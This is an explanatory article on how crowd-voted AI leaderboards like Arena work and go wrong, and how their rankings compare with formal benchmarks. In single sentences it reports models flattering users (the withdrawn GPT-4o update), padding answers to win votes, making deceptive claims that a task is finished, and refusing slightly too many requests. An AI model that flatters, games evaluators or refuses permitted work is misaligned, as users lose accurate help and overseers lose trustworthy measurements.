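On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Text Arena by 7 points. The top ten models were within 26 points of each other, and those in sixth to tenth place were within 3. Votes against other opponents also help estimate each model's rating, so Arena does not need 460,000 direct votes to measure a one-point lead, but it still needs many.

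Each vote involves two models, so an average model on the board has taken part in about 43,000 battles, of which perhaps 31,000 were decisive. Against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already known, a rough calculation gives its rating a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The sixth and tenth models could easily be in the opposite order. The position of the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, is less certain than this average suggests, because it had been on the board for less than four weeks. If it had 5,000 decisive votes, its margin of error would be about 10 points either way, which is more than its lead.

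Chiang and colleagues solved this by letting models share a rank. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. On another voted leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), four models shared third place. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the seventh-highest score but ranked fourth, because only three models had intervals entirely above its own.

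Under this rule, first place means only that no other model is clearly better. The rule is also cautious, since two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is statistically significant. Arena's November list instead numbers the models consecutively, even those with tied scores (two at 1,512 and two at 1,502), so readers have to remember that the order of third and fourth place may not reflect a real difference.

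### Separating style from substance

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap model GPT-4o-mini ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena, above models that most experts considered more capable. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* noted the model's distinctive use of lists and line breaks, and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests. If voters like long, neatly formatted answers, a model can gain points without being more accurate.

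LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. The ordinary calculation explains each vote by the difference between the two models' strengths. Style control adds the differences between their answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. It estimates how much each feature sways voters in general and rates the models with style held equal.

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 20/1,020, or 2 per cent, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 33 per cent. This reflects how readers see length, since they easily notice 20 extra tokens in a short answer but hardly notice them in a long one.

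Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual when normalising data, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win 56 per cent of the time between otherwise equal models. That is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

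The correction moved some models a long way.

| Model | Rank without control | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three models that had tied for sixth moved to fourth, eleventh and eighteenth. The top model stayed first, so its lead did not depend on these features.

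LMSYS acknowledges that style control can't fully separate a preference for longer answers from a preference for better ones. A worked solution to a mathematics problem, for example, is longer than a bare answer and often better, so the correction may remove some credit for useful explanation. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials, which could show voters the same content in different formats.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji and emotional tone to the features counted as style. In August 2025 Arena switched to uncorrected ratings by default for its Search leaderboard, after finding that style affected votes differently there. Uncorrected ratings include the effect of style, which may reasonably matter to someone choosing a chatbot for the public, because the public will see the formatting too.

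### What voting does well

Visitors write new prompts every day, so there is no fixed set of questions to leak into training data. Some prompts are repeats, though, and Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of the question about how many r's are in "strawberry". A test can also have fresh questions without using votes. For example, weekly programming contests supply new problems that have definite answers.

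The greater advantage of voting is that it can cover tasks with no answer key. There is no single correct apology to a neighbour or plan for a weekend in Lisbon, but the person who asked for one can usually choose between two. Voters also do not have to share a marking scheme. One person's six out of ten might be another's eight, but a strict voter and a lenient one can easily agree on which answer is better.

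Hiding the models' names also gives a new model from a small company the same chance with each prompt as one from Google. Voters who know that an answer comes from a famous model may judge it more kindly, and a less well-known developer would have trouble overcoming that.

### Leaderboards with narrower rules

Some voted leaderboards limit who may vote. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, restricts its Showdown ranking to verified users with one account each. This makes it harder to vote repeatedly under different names, and it lets Scale AI describe the voters. In September 2025 their median age was 31 and 88.6 per cent had a college degree. But a law degree doesn't help much in checking an answer about chemistry, and these voters also liked long answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67 per cent of comparisons, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 per cent.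 Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth when the ranking was adjusted for style.

The questions also differed, with only 12.4 per cent of the prompts concerning coding. Users vote during ordinary conversations, and one of the two answers comes from the model they were already using. Models with extended thinking did better on hard prompts but not in the overall ranking, because hard prompts were uncommon. A ranking that is accurate for everyday chat could therefore mislead a company choosing a model for difficult technical work.

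Other leaderboards limit what people judge. Design Arena focuses on design, where voters can see much of what matters by looking. For each prompt, a visitor ranks designs from four models through five head-to-head votes. This collects more votes from each visitor, but five votes by one person on the same four designs are less informative than five votes by different people on different prompts. Voters may also miss faults that do not show on the screen, such as insecure code.

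Arena's Expert ranking uses only votes on the most demanding prompts, which were 5.5 per cent of all prompts when the ranking began in November 2025. With so few votes, the intervals would be about four times as wide as on the full board. The restriction is worthwhile only if harder prompts spread the models' scores further apart, and Arena reports that they do.

### Why a rating has no pass mark

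A rating ranks models against each other, but a milestone concerns whether a system can do something. The rating scale's zero point is arbitrary, since adding 500 points to every model would leave the differences between ratings, and so all the predictions, unchanged. Scale AI fixes its scale by setting one model, Llama 4 Maverick, at 1,000. "An AI reaches 1,500" is therefore not a usable milestone on its own. Ratings can also shift when a site adds old votes or changes its filters, as Arena's did in 2026, so a model could reach 1,500 without any change in what it can do.

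A model can have a large lead and still fail. Suppose visitors compare models A and B on 1,000 legal questions, and vote "both are bad" 800 times, for A 110 times and for B 90 times. If the "both are bad" votes are left out, A has won 55 per cent of the rest and leads by 35 points, the same lead it would have if it had won 550 of 1,000 decisive votes. If each "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, A leads by 7 points. Neither figure shows that visitors rejected both answers four times out of five.

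The share of "both are bad" votes is closer to a pass mark, but voters' standards for casting that vote can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that the share rose over time even for pairs of unchanged models.

A milestone can still use votes if someone sets a point of comparison and a threshold beforehand. A participant in *Human level representation?* proposed including answers by people alongside those of the models. A system could then pass or fail according to whether voters prefer its answer to a professional's in at least half of decisive votes. Another participant asked whether the people would be allowed to do research, since otherwise many of their answers would be "I don't know". The criteria would have to specify whether research is allowed, who the professionals are, and how long they have. A pass would still show only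 that voters preferred the AI's answers. They might well prefer a fluent legal letter that cites a made-up case, unless someone looks the case up before voting.

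## How vote-based rankings go wrong

Arena's ratings are fair only if every model enters on the same terms and voters pick the better answer. Audits have found problems with both conditions. Some problems favour particular developers, while others only make the ranking of the top models less certain than it looks.

### Testing many versions and releasing one

The most detailed audit is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Shivalika Singh and colleagues released in April 2025. They studied records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and collected battles from the live site to see who was testing unreleased models. Between January and March 2025 they found 27 unreleased model versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer that competes on the site and had complained that its model appeared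 too rarely.

A developer that tests 27 versions of a model can publish only the highest score, which is partly luck. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions, and each gets about 1,200 decisive votes, enough for a standard error of 10 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 15 points. That is more than half the gap between first and tenth place on Text Arena in November 2026.

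| Equal versions tested | Average boost, standard error of 10 points | Average boost, standard error of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method behind the table gives about 14 points for the same case, so the two roughly agree on the size of the effect. The response adds that the boost fades as people vote on the released model. It does, but if the old votes still count, half the boost remains when there are as many new votes as old ones. The boost is therefore largest at launch, when the ranking gets the most attention.

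Helping developers find their best model is good, as the organisers also say, but the published score will still be too high. If the true scores of the ten versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measured score has a standard error of 10, the winner will look about 22 points better than average but will really be only about 11 points better.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger but inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in a summary box and about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. Both come from simulations, and LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from ten versions would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is a very wide spread for versions of one model.

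The researchers also tested the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the organisers that they were the same. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the intervals overlap and that the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since with these margins of error two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer who submits many versions takes advantage of this same noise, so the result also supports the researchers' complaint.

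The two sides also disagreed about whether the practice was secret. The researchers called it an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena answered that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. However, it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

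Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before its release. The tag stays until enough new votes come in. It warns readers that selection may have inflated the score, but it does not correct the score or show how many versions the developer tried. Arena could remove the bias by counting only votes cast after release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since July 1, but it did not give a reason in its announcement.

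### Who learns from the votes

A company that runs its own model also sees every prompt the site's visitors send to that model, so companies whose models appear in more battles collect more material for training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent. A single model from one of these companies could appear in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3 per cent for a model from the start-up Reka.

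LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also objected that the audit had put the share of open models at 8.8 per cent when the true figure was 40.9 per cent. Most of this disagreement comes from the definition of "open". In a later version of the audit, fully open-source models have 8.9 per cent of the data. Open-weight models, which people can download but whose developers disclose less about how they made them, have another 29.7 per cent. The total is 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure.

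To test whether the data helps, the researchers trained three copies of one model on different mixtures. They used GPT-4o to judge the copies' answers against Llama 3.1 8B's on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

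The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, fell slightly. LMArena replied that the experiment used fixed prompts and an AI judge, so it does not show that a model would gain as much in human votes. This is a fair objection to the audit's headline claim of a 112 per cent improvement, but the experiment is still good evidence that training on Arena conversations can make answers more appealing to a judge without increasing the model's knowledge.

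Arena's prompts are also not all new. The researchers found that 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Arena has since limited how often repeated prompts count, but it still gives developers conversation data from their unreleased models.

### Models that leave before the questions change

Arena also retires models, which can distort the ratings of those that remain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired.

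In a simplified version of the researchers' simulation, model B beats model D 90 per cent of the time on one kind of task and 20 per cent on another. If visitors ask for both kinds equally often, B wins 55 per cent of its battles with D, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. If the site retires D before visitors start asking for the second kind, B's record against D stays at 90 per cent, and its lead is 382 points. In the full simulation of four models, retiring one halfway through changed the order of the other three.

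Visitors' questions change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but left the site in 2023 may therefore have too low a rating.

In July 2025, Arena started giving more weight to battles between models that are rarely paired. The change corrects for uneven vote counts, but it cannot show how a retired model would have handled newer questions. Readers comparing an old model's rating with a new one's should first check that both models were active at the same time.

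### What Arena has changed

*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations. By October 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* fully met one and partly met another.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Not adopted. Developers get the results privately and may withdraw a model |
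| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Developers may test several, with no stated limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Not adopted. Reasons for retiring a model include a newer version or cheaper, better rivals |
| Choose pairs according to how uncertain their ratings are | Partly met. Public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions, and the calculation adjusts for uneven numbers |
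| List every retired model | Adopted |

The first two recommendations matter most for selective submission. If Arena published every private score, anyone could calculate how much of the winner's lead was probably luck.

Arena has also become less specific about what it will publish. LMArena promised in its older *Chatbot Arena Policy* that from July 2025 it would release all the votes behind its public leaderboard, so that others could reproduce the ranking. The 2026 policy says only that Arena releases "a fraction" of its data. Outsiders need the full record to repeat the ranking calculation or the 2025 audit.

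### The Llama 4 model that people could not download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. The launch announcement, which Willison quotes, said an "experimental chat version" had a rating of 1,417 on LMArena. The version that people could download was different.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second, or fifth after the correction for style. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it. The Decoder warns that many models had nearly equal scores, so the drop in rank exaggerates the difference in quality. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which combines results from formal tests, ranks the downloadable version 15th of the 101 models Epoch AI tracked at the time.

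LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, which show long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Surge AI describes asking Maverick what time it was and getting bulleted options in bold text that never answered the question. The style correction at the time covered length and formatting but not emoticons or tone, so the drop from second to fifth may understate how much the model gained from its style.

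Meta's presentation and LMArena's rules were both at fault for the misleading Llama 4 rating. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, no rule expressly banned customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. But readers could not tell from the name that the rating did not apply to the model they could use.

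Arena's rules are now stricter. A developer that offers a model on Arena shortly before its public release must confirm in writing that the Arena and public versions are identical. Arena removes the model if the versions differ or if the developer does not release it within two weeks. These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the public leaderboard, though enforcing them depends on someone noticing a difference.

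The same model can behave differently under different instructions. Arena's 30 April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This choice could matter a great deal, since a persona prompt roughly doubled the rate at which people took GPT-4.5 for human in the Turing test. The October policy no longer mentions the option, but anyone choosing a model from a leaderboard should still check that the version and settings match those they will get.

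### A first place that depends on two votes

A ranking can also be unreliable when nobody has tried to influence it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, investigated how few votes they would have to delete to change the top-ranked model. There are too many combinations of votes to try them all, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. Deleting two of about 60,000 votes (0.003 per cent) was enough to put a different model first on Chatbot Arena.

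This is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers looked for the most damaging votes to remove. Losing two votes at random would almost never change anything. A result this fragile also occurs only when two models are nearly tied. For example, if model A has beaten model B 5,001 times and lost 4,999 times, deleting three of A's wins puts B ahead. With a 7-point lead, like that of Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026, the record would be about 5,100 wins to 4,900, and you would have to delete 201 of the wins, or 2 per cent of the votes, to reverse it.

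The finding therefore gives readers good reason to ignore announcements of a narrow first place, but little reason to distrust large gaps between models. When a lead is too narrow to trust, the models' confidence intervals usually overlap. In July 2025, Arena introduced new weights that widened its intervals, and it warned readers to expect more ties.

Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-bench were more robust than crowd rankings, which they think is likely because MT-bench uses expert judges and carefully written questions. They also found that AI judges' verdicts were about as fragile as people's votes, so replacing the crowd with a model would not solve the problem.

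Some votes contain almost no information. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there", and visitors still picked a winner 79 per cent of the time. They make up less than 1 per cent of the data studied, so they can hardly affect a large lead, but they far outnumber the two votes that decided first place.

### How many false votes it would take

Someone who wants to promote a model can also add votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested this on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models, to avoid interfering with the live site. A few hundred new votes were enough to raise a model's rank. This is an estimate of what is possible and does not show that any developer has done it.

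New models are the most exposed to false votes because they have fewer genuine ones. Suppose 300 false votes for a model get past the filters. If the model has 5,000 genuine decisive votes, evenly split against equally rated opponents, the false votes add about 20 points to its rating. If it has 31,000 genuine decisive votes, about the average on Text Arena, they add about 3 points.

Smaller leaderboards are easier to manipulate for the same reason. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), a paper from November, predicts that its attacks would work on boards with about 100,000 votes, such as Arena's code and search rankings. Text Arena has more than 90 times as many, so the same attacks would probably need many more votes there.

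No defence makes cheating impossible. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) therefore judges defences by how much they raise an attacker's costs. Without a voting limit, one account can cast any number of votes at very low cost. With a limit of ten votes per account, 500 false votes would take 50 accounts. Identity checks like Scale AI's make those accounts harder to get.

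*Leaderboard Hacking* suggests defenses against other kinds of attack. Blocking automated accounts helps against false votes, and grouping similar prompts prevents a flood of one kind of prompt from dominating the result. A different counting rule, the harmonic Borda count, could protect against people who enter extra models to help another model.

In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026 it said it was applying its filters more consistently, and that this had changed the rankings very little. The small change is mildly reassuring, but a careful attacker would try to vote like everyone else. Readers can do little to detect manipulation themselves because the public ranking does not show who cast the votes.

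### Answers that win without being right

Honest voters may prefer a worse answer, and this is the hardest fault to correct. Voters' preference for long answers does not show how often this happens, because longer answers are sometimes better. Finding out requires checking the answers separately from the votes.

Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one example, voters chose an answer that invented a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI sells human evaluation, so it benefits if people distrust free public votes.

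The 52 per cent figure can't hold for all of Arena's votes. It would mean that the crowd does no better than tossing a coin, and random votes would give every model about the same rating, but Arena's ratings differ widely. The figure depends on how Surge AI chose the 500 votes and how it counted ties. It would also be high if many of the votes were between similar answers, where two careful people could easily disagree. The examples prove that answers with factual errors can win, but the figure is a poor estimate of how often they do.

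There is also evidence, from a product rather than a leaderboard, that people reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, and said the company had relied too much on users' short-term feedback. Arena votes are also short-term feedback, since visitors usually vote within minutes, before finding out whether the advice was any good.

Arena keeps finding new influences on voters. In May 2026 it reported that people who had come to chat with a single model favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. They may have favoured the same company's models because they liked a consistent tone, or because a model fits in better with earlier answers written by its own family. Arena now corrects for both influences, as it does for length and formatting.

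Style corrections adjust only for features that someone has measured. An answer can sound confident without using more words, headings or emoticons than its rival, and a voter's preference for it will then still count as a sign of quality. A large difference between a model's ordinary and style-corrected ranks is a useful warning, but a small difference does not show that its answers are true.

In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which measures failures such as false attribution and deceptive claims that a task is finished. It uses sessions in which models carry out tasks as agents, so it does not cover ordinary votes on text. Arena could have specialists check a random sample of those votes and publish how often the winning answer contained a factual error that the losing one did not. A sample of 500 votes would estimate that rate to within about 4 percentage points.

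## Comparing vote-based rankings with formal evaluations

If voters sometimes prefer a wrong answer, a ranking built from their votes should differ from one built from scored tests. Researchers usually use a correlation to measure how closely two rankings agree. A value of 1 means both put the models in the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. Published correlations range from −0.30 to above 0.96. Some of that variation reflects what the tests cover, but much of it probably comes from which models the researchers included.

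### Setting up a fair comparison

Comparing a vote-based ranking with a formal evaluation requires both to cover the same versions of the same models. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, compared formal tests with votes on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. They matched a model only if its identifier was the same in both places or if they had checked by hand that two names meant the same version. Under this rule, only 38 of the 116 models in their ranking had a match on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests, and ten had a match on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

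The settings have to match too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at maximum reasoning effort and 43 at low effort on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, another combined score. The top six models on the index were within 6 points of one another in September 2026, so a mismatched setting could easily move a model several places in the ranking.

The way testers reach a system can change its rank. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compares rankings of the same systems tested through an API (the connection programmers use) and through a chat window. Across nine tests, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.52. The correlation was 0.96 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but 0.07 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Modern systems answer nearly every GSM8K question correctly, so a few questions may be enough to reorder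 them.

Leaderboards also change from week to week, so the two sets of scores should come from about the same date. Zilinskas and colleagues used data from July 2026 and kept a copy of the matched scores. This was wise, because the web address for Epoch AI's data later returned a different file.

The usual measure of agreement between the two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and the sum is over all n models.

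Repeating the calculation for the leading models alone is useful because those are the ones people argue about. The following example uses ten invented models whose order is the same in both rankings from sixth place down.

| Model | Rank by votes | Rank on the test | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| F to J | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 | 0 |

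The squares add up to 20. For all ten models the correlation is 1 − 120/990, or 0.88, which looks like strong agreement. For the top five it is 1 − 120/120, or zero. Even if the test had ranked the top five in reverse order, the overall correlation would still have been 0.76. The effect grows with the length of the list. If two rankings of 100 models agreed on the bottom 90 but were unrelated on the top ten, the overall correlation would be 0.999.

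Random error in the scores also makes a low correlation among the leaders easy to misread. Suppose two instruments measure exactly the same ability, each with errors that have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, the expected correlation is 0.998. Among leaders whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 5 points, it drops to 0.5. Small groups make this worse, since with five models only an identical or exactly reversed order is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

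### What published comparisons have found

All the figures in the table are Spearman correlations. The newest come from *RSI Arena* (October 2026), which uses its own human votes on ten models. Zilinskas and colleagues published their figures on 30 September. *Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has older figures that cover up to 66 models on Chatbot Arena.

| Work | Voters | Compared with | Models | Correlation |
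|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RSI Arena* | Its own | Progress over all its benchmarks | 10 | 0.73 |
| | | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 10 | 0.77 |
| | | AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 10 | 0.10 |
| | | HMMT (competition mathematics) | 10 | −0.30 |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | Compar:IA | Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.72 |
| | | GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.75 |
| | | FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 |
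| | | LiveBench (objective questions on several subjects) | 17 | 0.42 |
| Yin and colleagues | Chatbot Arena | MMLU-Pro (harder multiple-choice questions) | 66 | 0.90 |
| | | LiveBench | 66 | 0.93 |
| | | HELM Lite (a mixed set of tests) | 66 | 0.75 |

A correlation of about 0.7 is close to the median rank correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between pairs of tests in a set of 17. Votes therefore predict the results of a formal test roughly as well as another formal test does. They do less well against the ECI than this suggests, since an index that averages many tests should be easier to predict than a single test.

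The older figures are higher, and the range of models is a likely reason. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that comparisons over a long period inflate correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Arena ratings also rise with release date, according to the forum post *What is LMArena actually measuring?*, whose author admits to having no idea what the ratings optimise for. Anything else that rises with release date will correlate with them. But range alone can't explain a drop as large as the one on LiveBench, from 0.93 to 0.42. The voters, the language and the models all differed, and an estimate from 17 models is imprecise.

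What a test asks for matters at least as much. In *RSI Arena*, WildBench, in which an AI model judges chat answers, matched the human votes most closely, with a correlation of 0.95. Competition mathematics hardly matched them. A model can do better on such problems by reasoning for longer before it gives a short final answer, whereas voters chose the longer answer in 72 per cent of decisive votes. So a high correlation between votes and an AI-judged test may only mean that people and AI judges have similar tastes. But AI judges do not always agree with voters. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) reports an average of 0.48 between AI-judged rankings and Arena's on a different measure, Kendall's tau.

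Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is usually lower than Spearman's measure. In the invented example, tau is 0.78 and Spearman's is 0.88, so the 0.48 is not directly comparable with the figures in the table. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which tests models in European languages, gives a tau of 0.60 between its own ranking of five models and Arena's, meaning that eight pairs are in the same order and two are in the opposite order. Five models are too few to conclude much from this.

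Zilinskas and colleagues found that correcting votes for style did not bring them closer to formal tests. After they corrected for formatting, the correlation was slightly lower on all seven tests that had enough models, though every difference could have been due to chance. The correction did change the ranking on Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, where switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the corrected order more believable, but neither model had a matching ECI score, so the comparison could not show whether those two moves were improvements.

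The rankings from two different crowds do not fully agree either. Compar:IA's ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with Arena's over 49 models, only slightly higher than its correlation with GPQA Diamond.

### The leading models in late 2026

Arena's votes and the two main combined indexes put different models at the top.

| Ranking | Date | Leading results |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, Text | 22 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon 1,527; Gemini 4 Argon 1,520; Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder 1,512; Claude Opus 5.5 1,507 |
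| Epoch Capabilities Index | 25 November 2026 | Highest score 173 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, version 4.3 | 7 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra 53; Claude Opus 5 51; Claude Fable 5 50; Muse Spark 1.3 48 |

The dates are too far apart for a proper comparison, and some of Arena's leaders did not exist in September. Even so, OpenAI's absence from Arena's top 15 on 22 November is striking, because it shared first place on the Intelligence Index in September and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked its newer GPT-6.2 Astra second by mid-November. Voters may like OpenAI's answers less, or Arena may not have had enough votes on the newest models to list them.

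On 18 November Artificial Analysis described Google's Gemini 4 Neon as a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon. Four days later Arena scored Carbon 15 points above Neon. Neither gap is large, and the two models may have run at different settings, but the two sources disagree about which model is better.

Three older models appear in all three rankings, and Arena has had a year to collect votes on them. The ECI scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, and the Intelligence Index scores come from The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*.

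| Model | Arena rank, 22 Nov 2026 | ECI, 25 Nov 2026 | Intelligence Index 4.0, Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 108th (high effort) | 155 | 50 (extra-high effort) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24th | 153 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47th (high effort) | 152 | 49 |

GPT-5.2 ranks first of the three models on both indexes but a distant last with Arena's voters. The models' index scores are so close that their order could easily be noise. Arena's ranks exaggerate the differences between models, since ratings are so close together that 84 places may be a modest number of points. The three models therefore seem about equally good at what the tests cover, and voters probably like GPT-5.2's answers least.

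To build the ECI, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each test, showing the score to expect at each level of ability. This puts models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it requires at least four test results for each model. It leaves out Elo-style ratings because its method needs scores between 0 and 1, so a correlation between the ECI and Arena is not circular. The Intelligence Index is less separate from such ratings. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the heaviest component of the June 2026 version, at 20 per cent, was an Elo rating based on work tasks, with a rotating panel of AI models as judges.

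### When experts judge the same answers

Crowd votes and formal tests use different questions and different judges, so a correlation between their results reflects both differences. To isolate the effect of the judges, researchers have to show the same answers to ordinary people and to specialists.

Chiang and colleagues compared visitors' votes with expert judgments in their 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena. Graduate students at Berkeley judged a sample of the site's battles without knowing how visitors had voted, looking up facts when they needed to. They agreed with the visitors in 72 to 83 per cent of cases, and with one another in 79 to 90 per cent. The researchers attributed most of the gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Surge AI found much less agreement, disagreeing with 52 per cent of votes, but the Berkeley test was fairly easy because every battle set GPT-4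 Turbo against a clearly weaker model. Experts and visitors would probably agree less often about two of today's leading models.

The gap can be much wider for literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models and trained writers imitate award-winning authors. Readers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, experts strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio for quality of 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. Ordinary readers gave mixed results. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's writing, with an odds ratio of 1.87. Since their preference changed when the writing improved, the experts had evidently been objecting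 to the writing itself, and ordinary readers had been less sensitive to its faults.

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 300 people rated answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors and others from an AI model, and physicians had sorted the AI's answers by accuracy. The participants rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers.

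These two disagreements call for different responses. A reader who enjoys a passage that a writing teacher finds clumsy is not wrong about enjoying it, and a company that sells light fiction may care more about the reader's opinion than the teacher's. But a patient who trusts inaccurate advice has made a mistake, and a larger group of patients would make the same one. When a question has a right answer that voters cannot check, their votes are weak evidence no matter how many there are.

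### Faults in the formal tests

The formal evaluations in these correlations also have errors. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check whether a model has fixed real faults in software. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe the audit behind that decision in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed and found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, but their summary of the audit does not depend on that argument.

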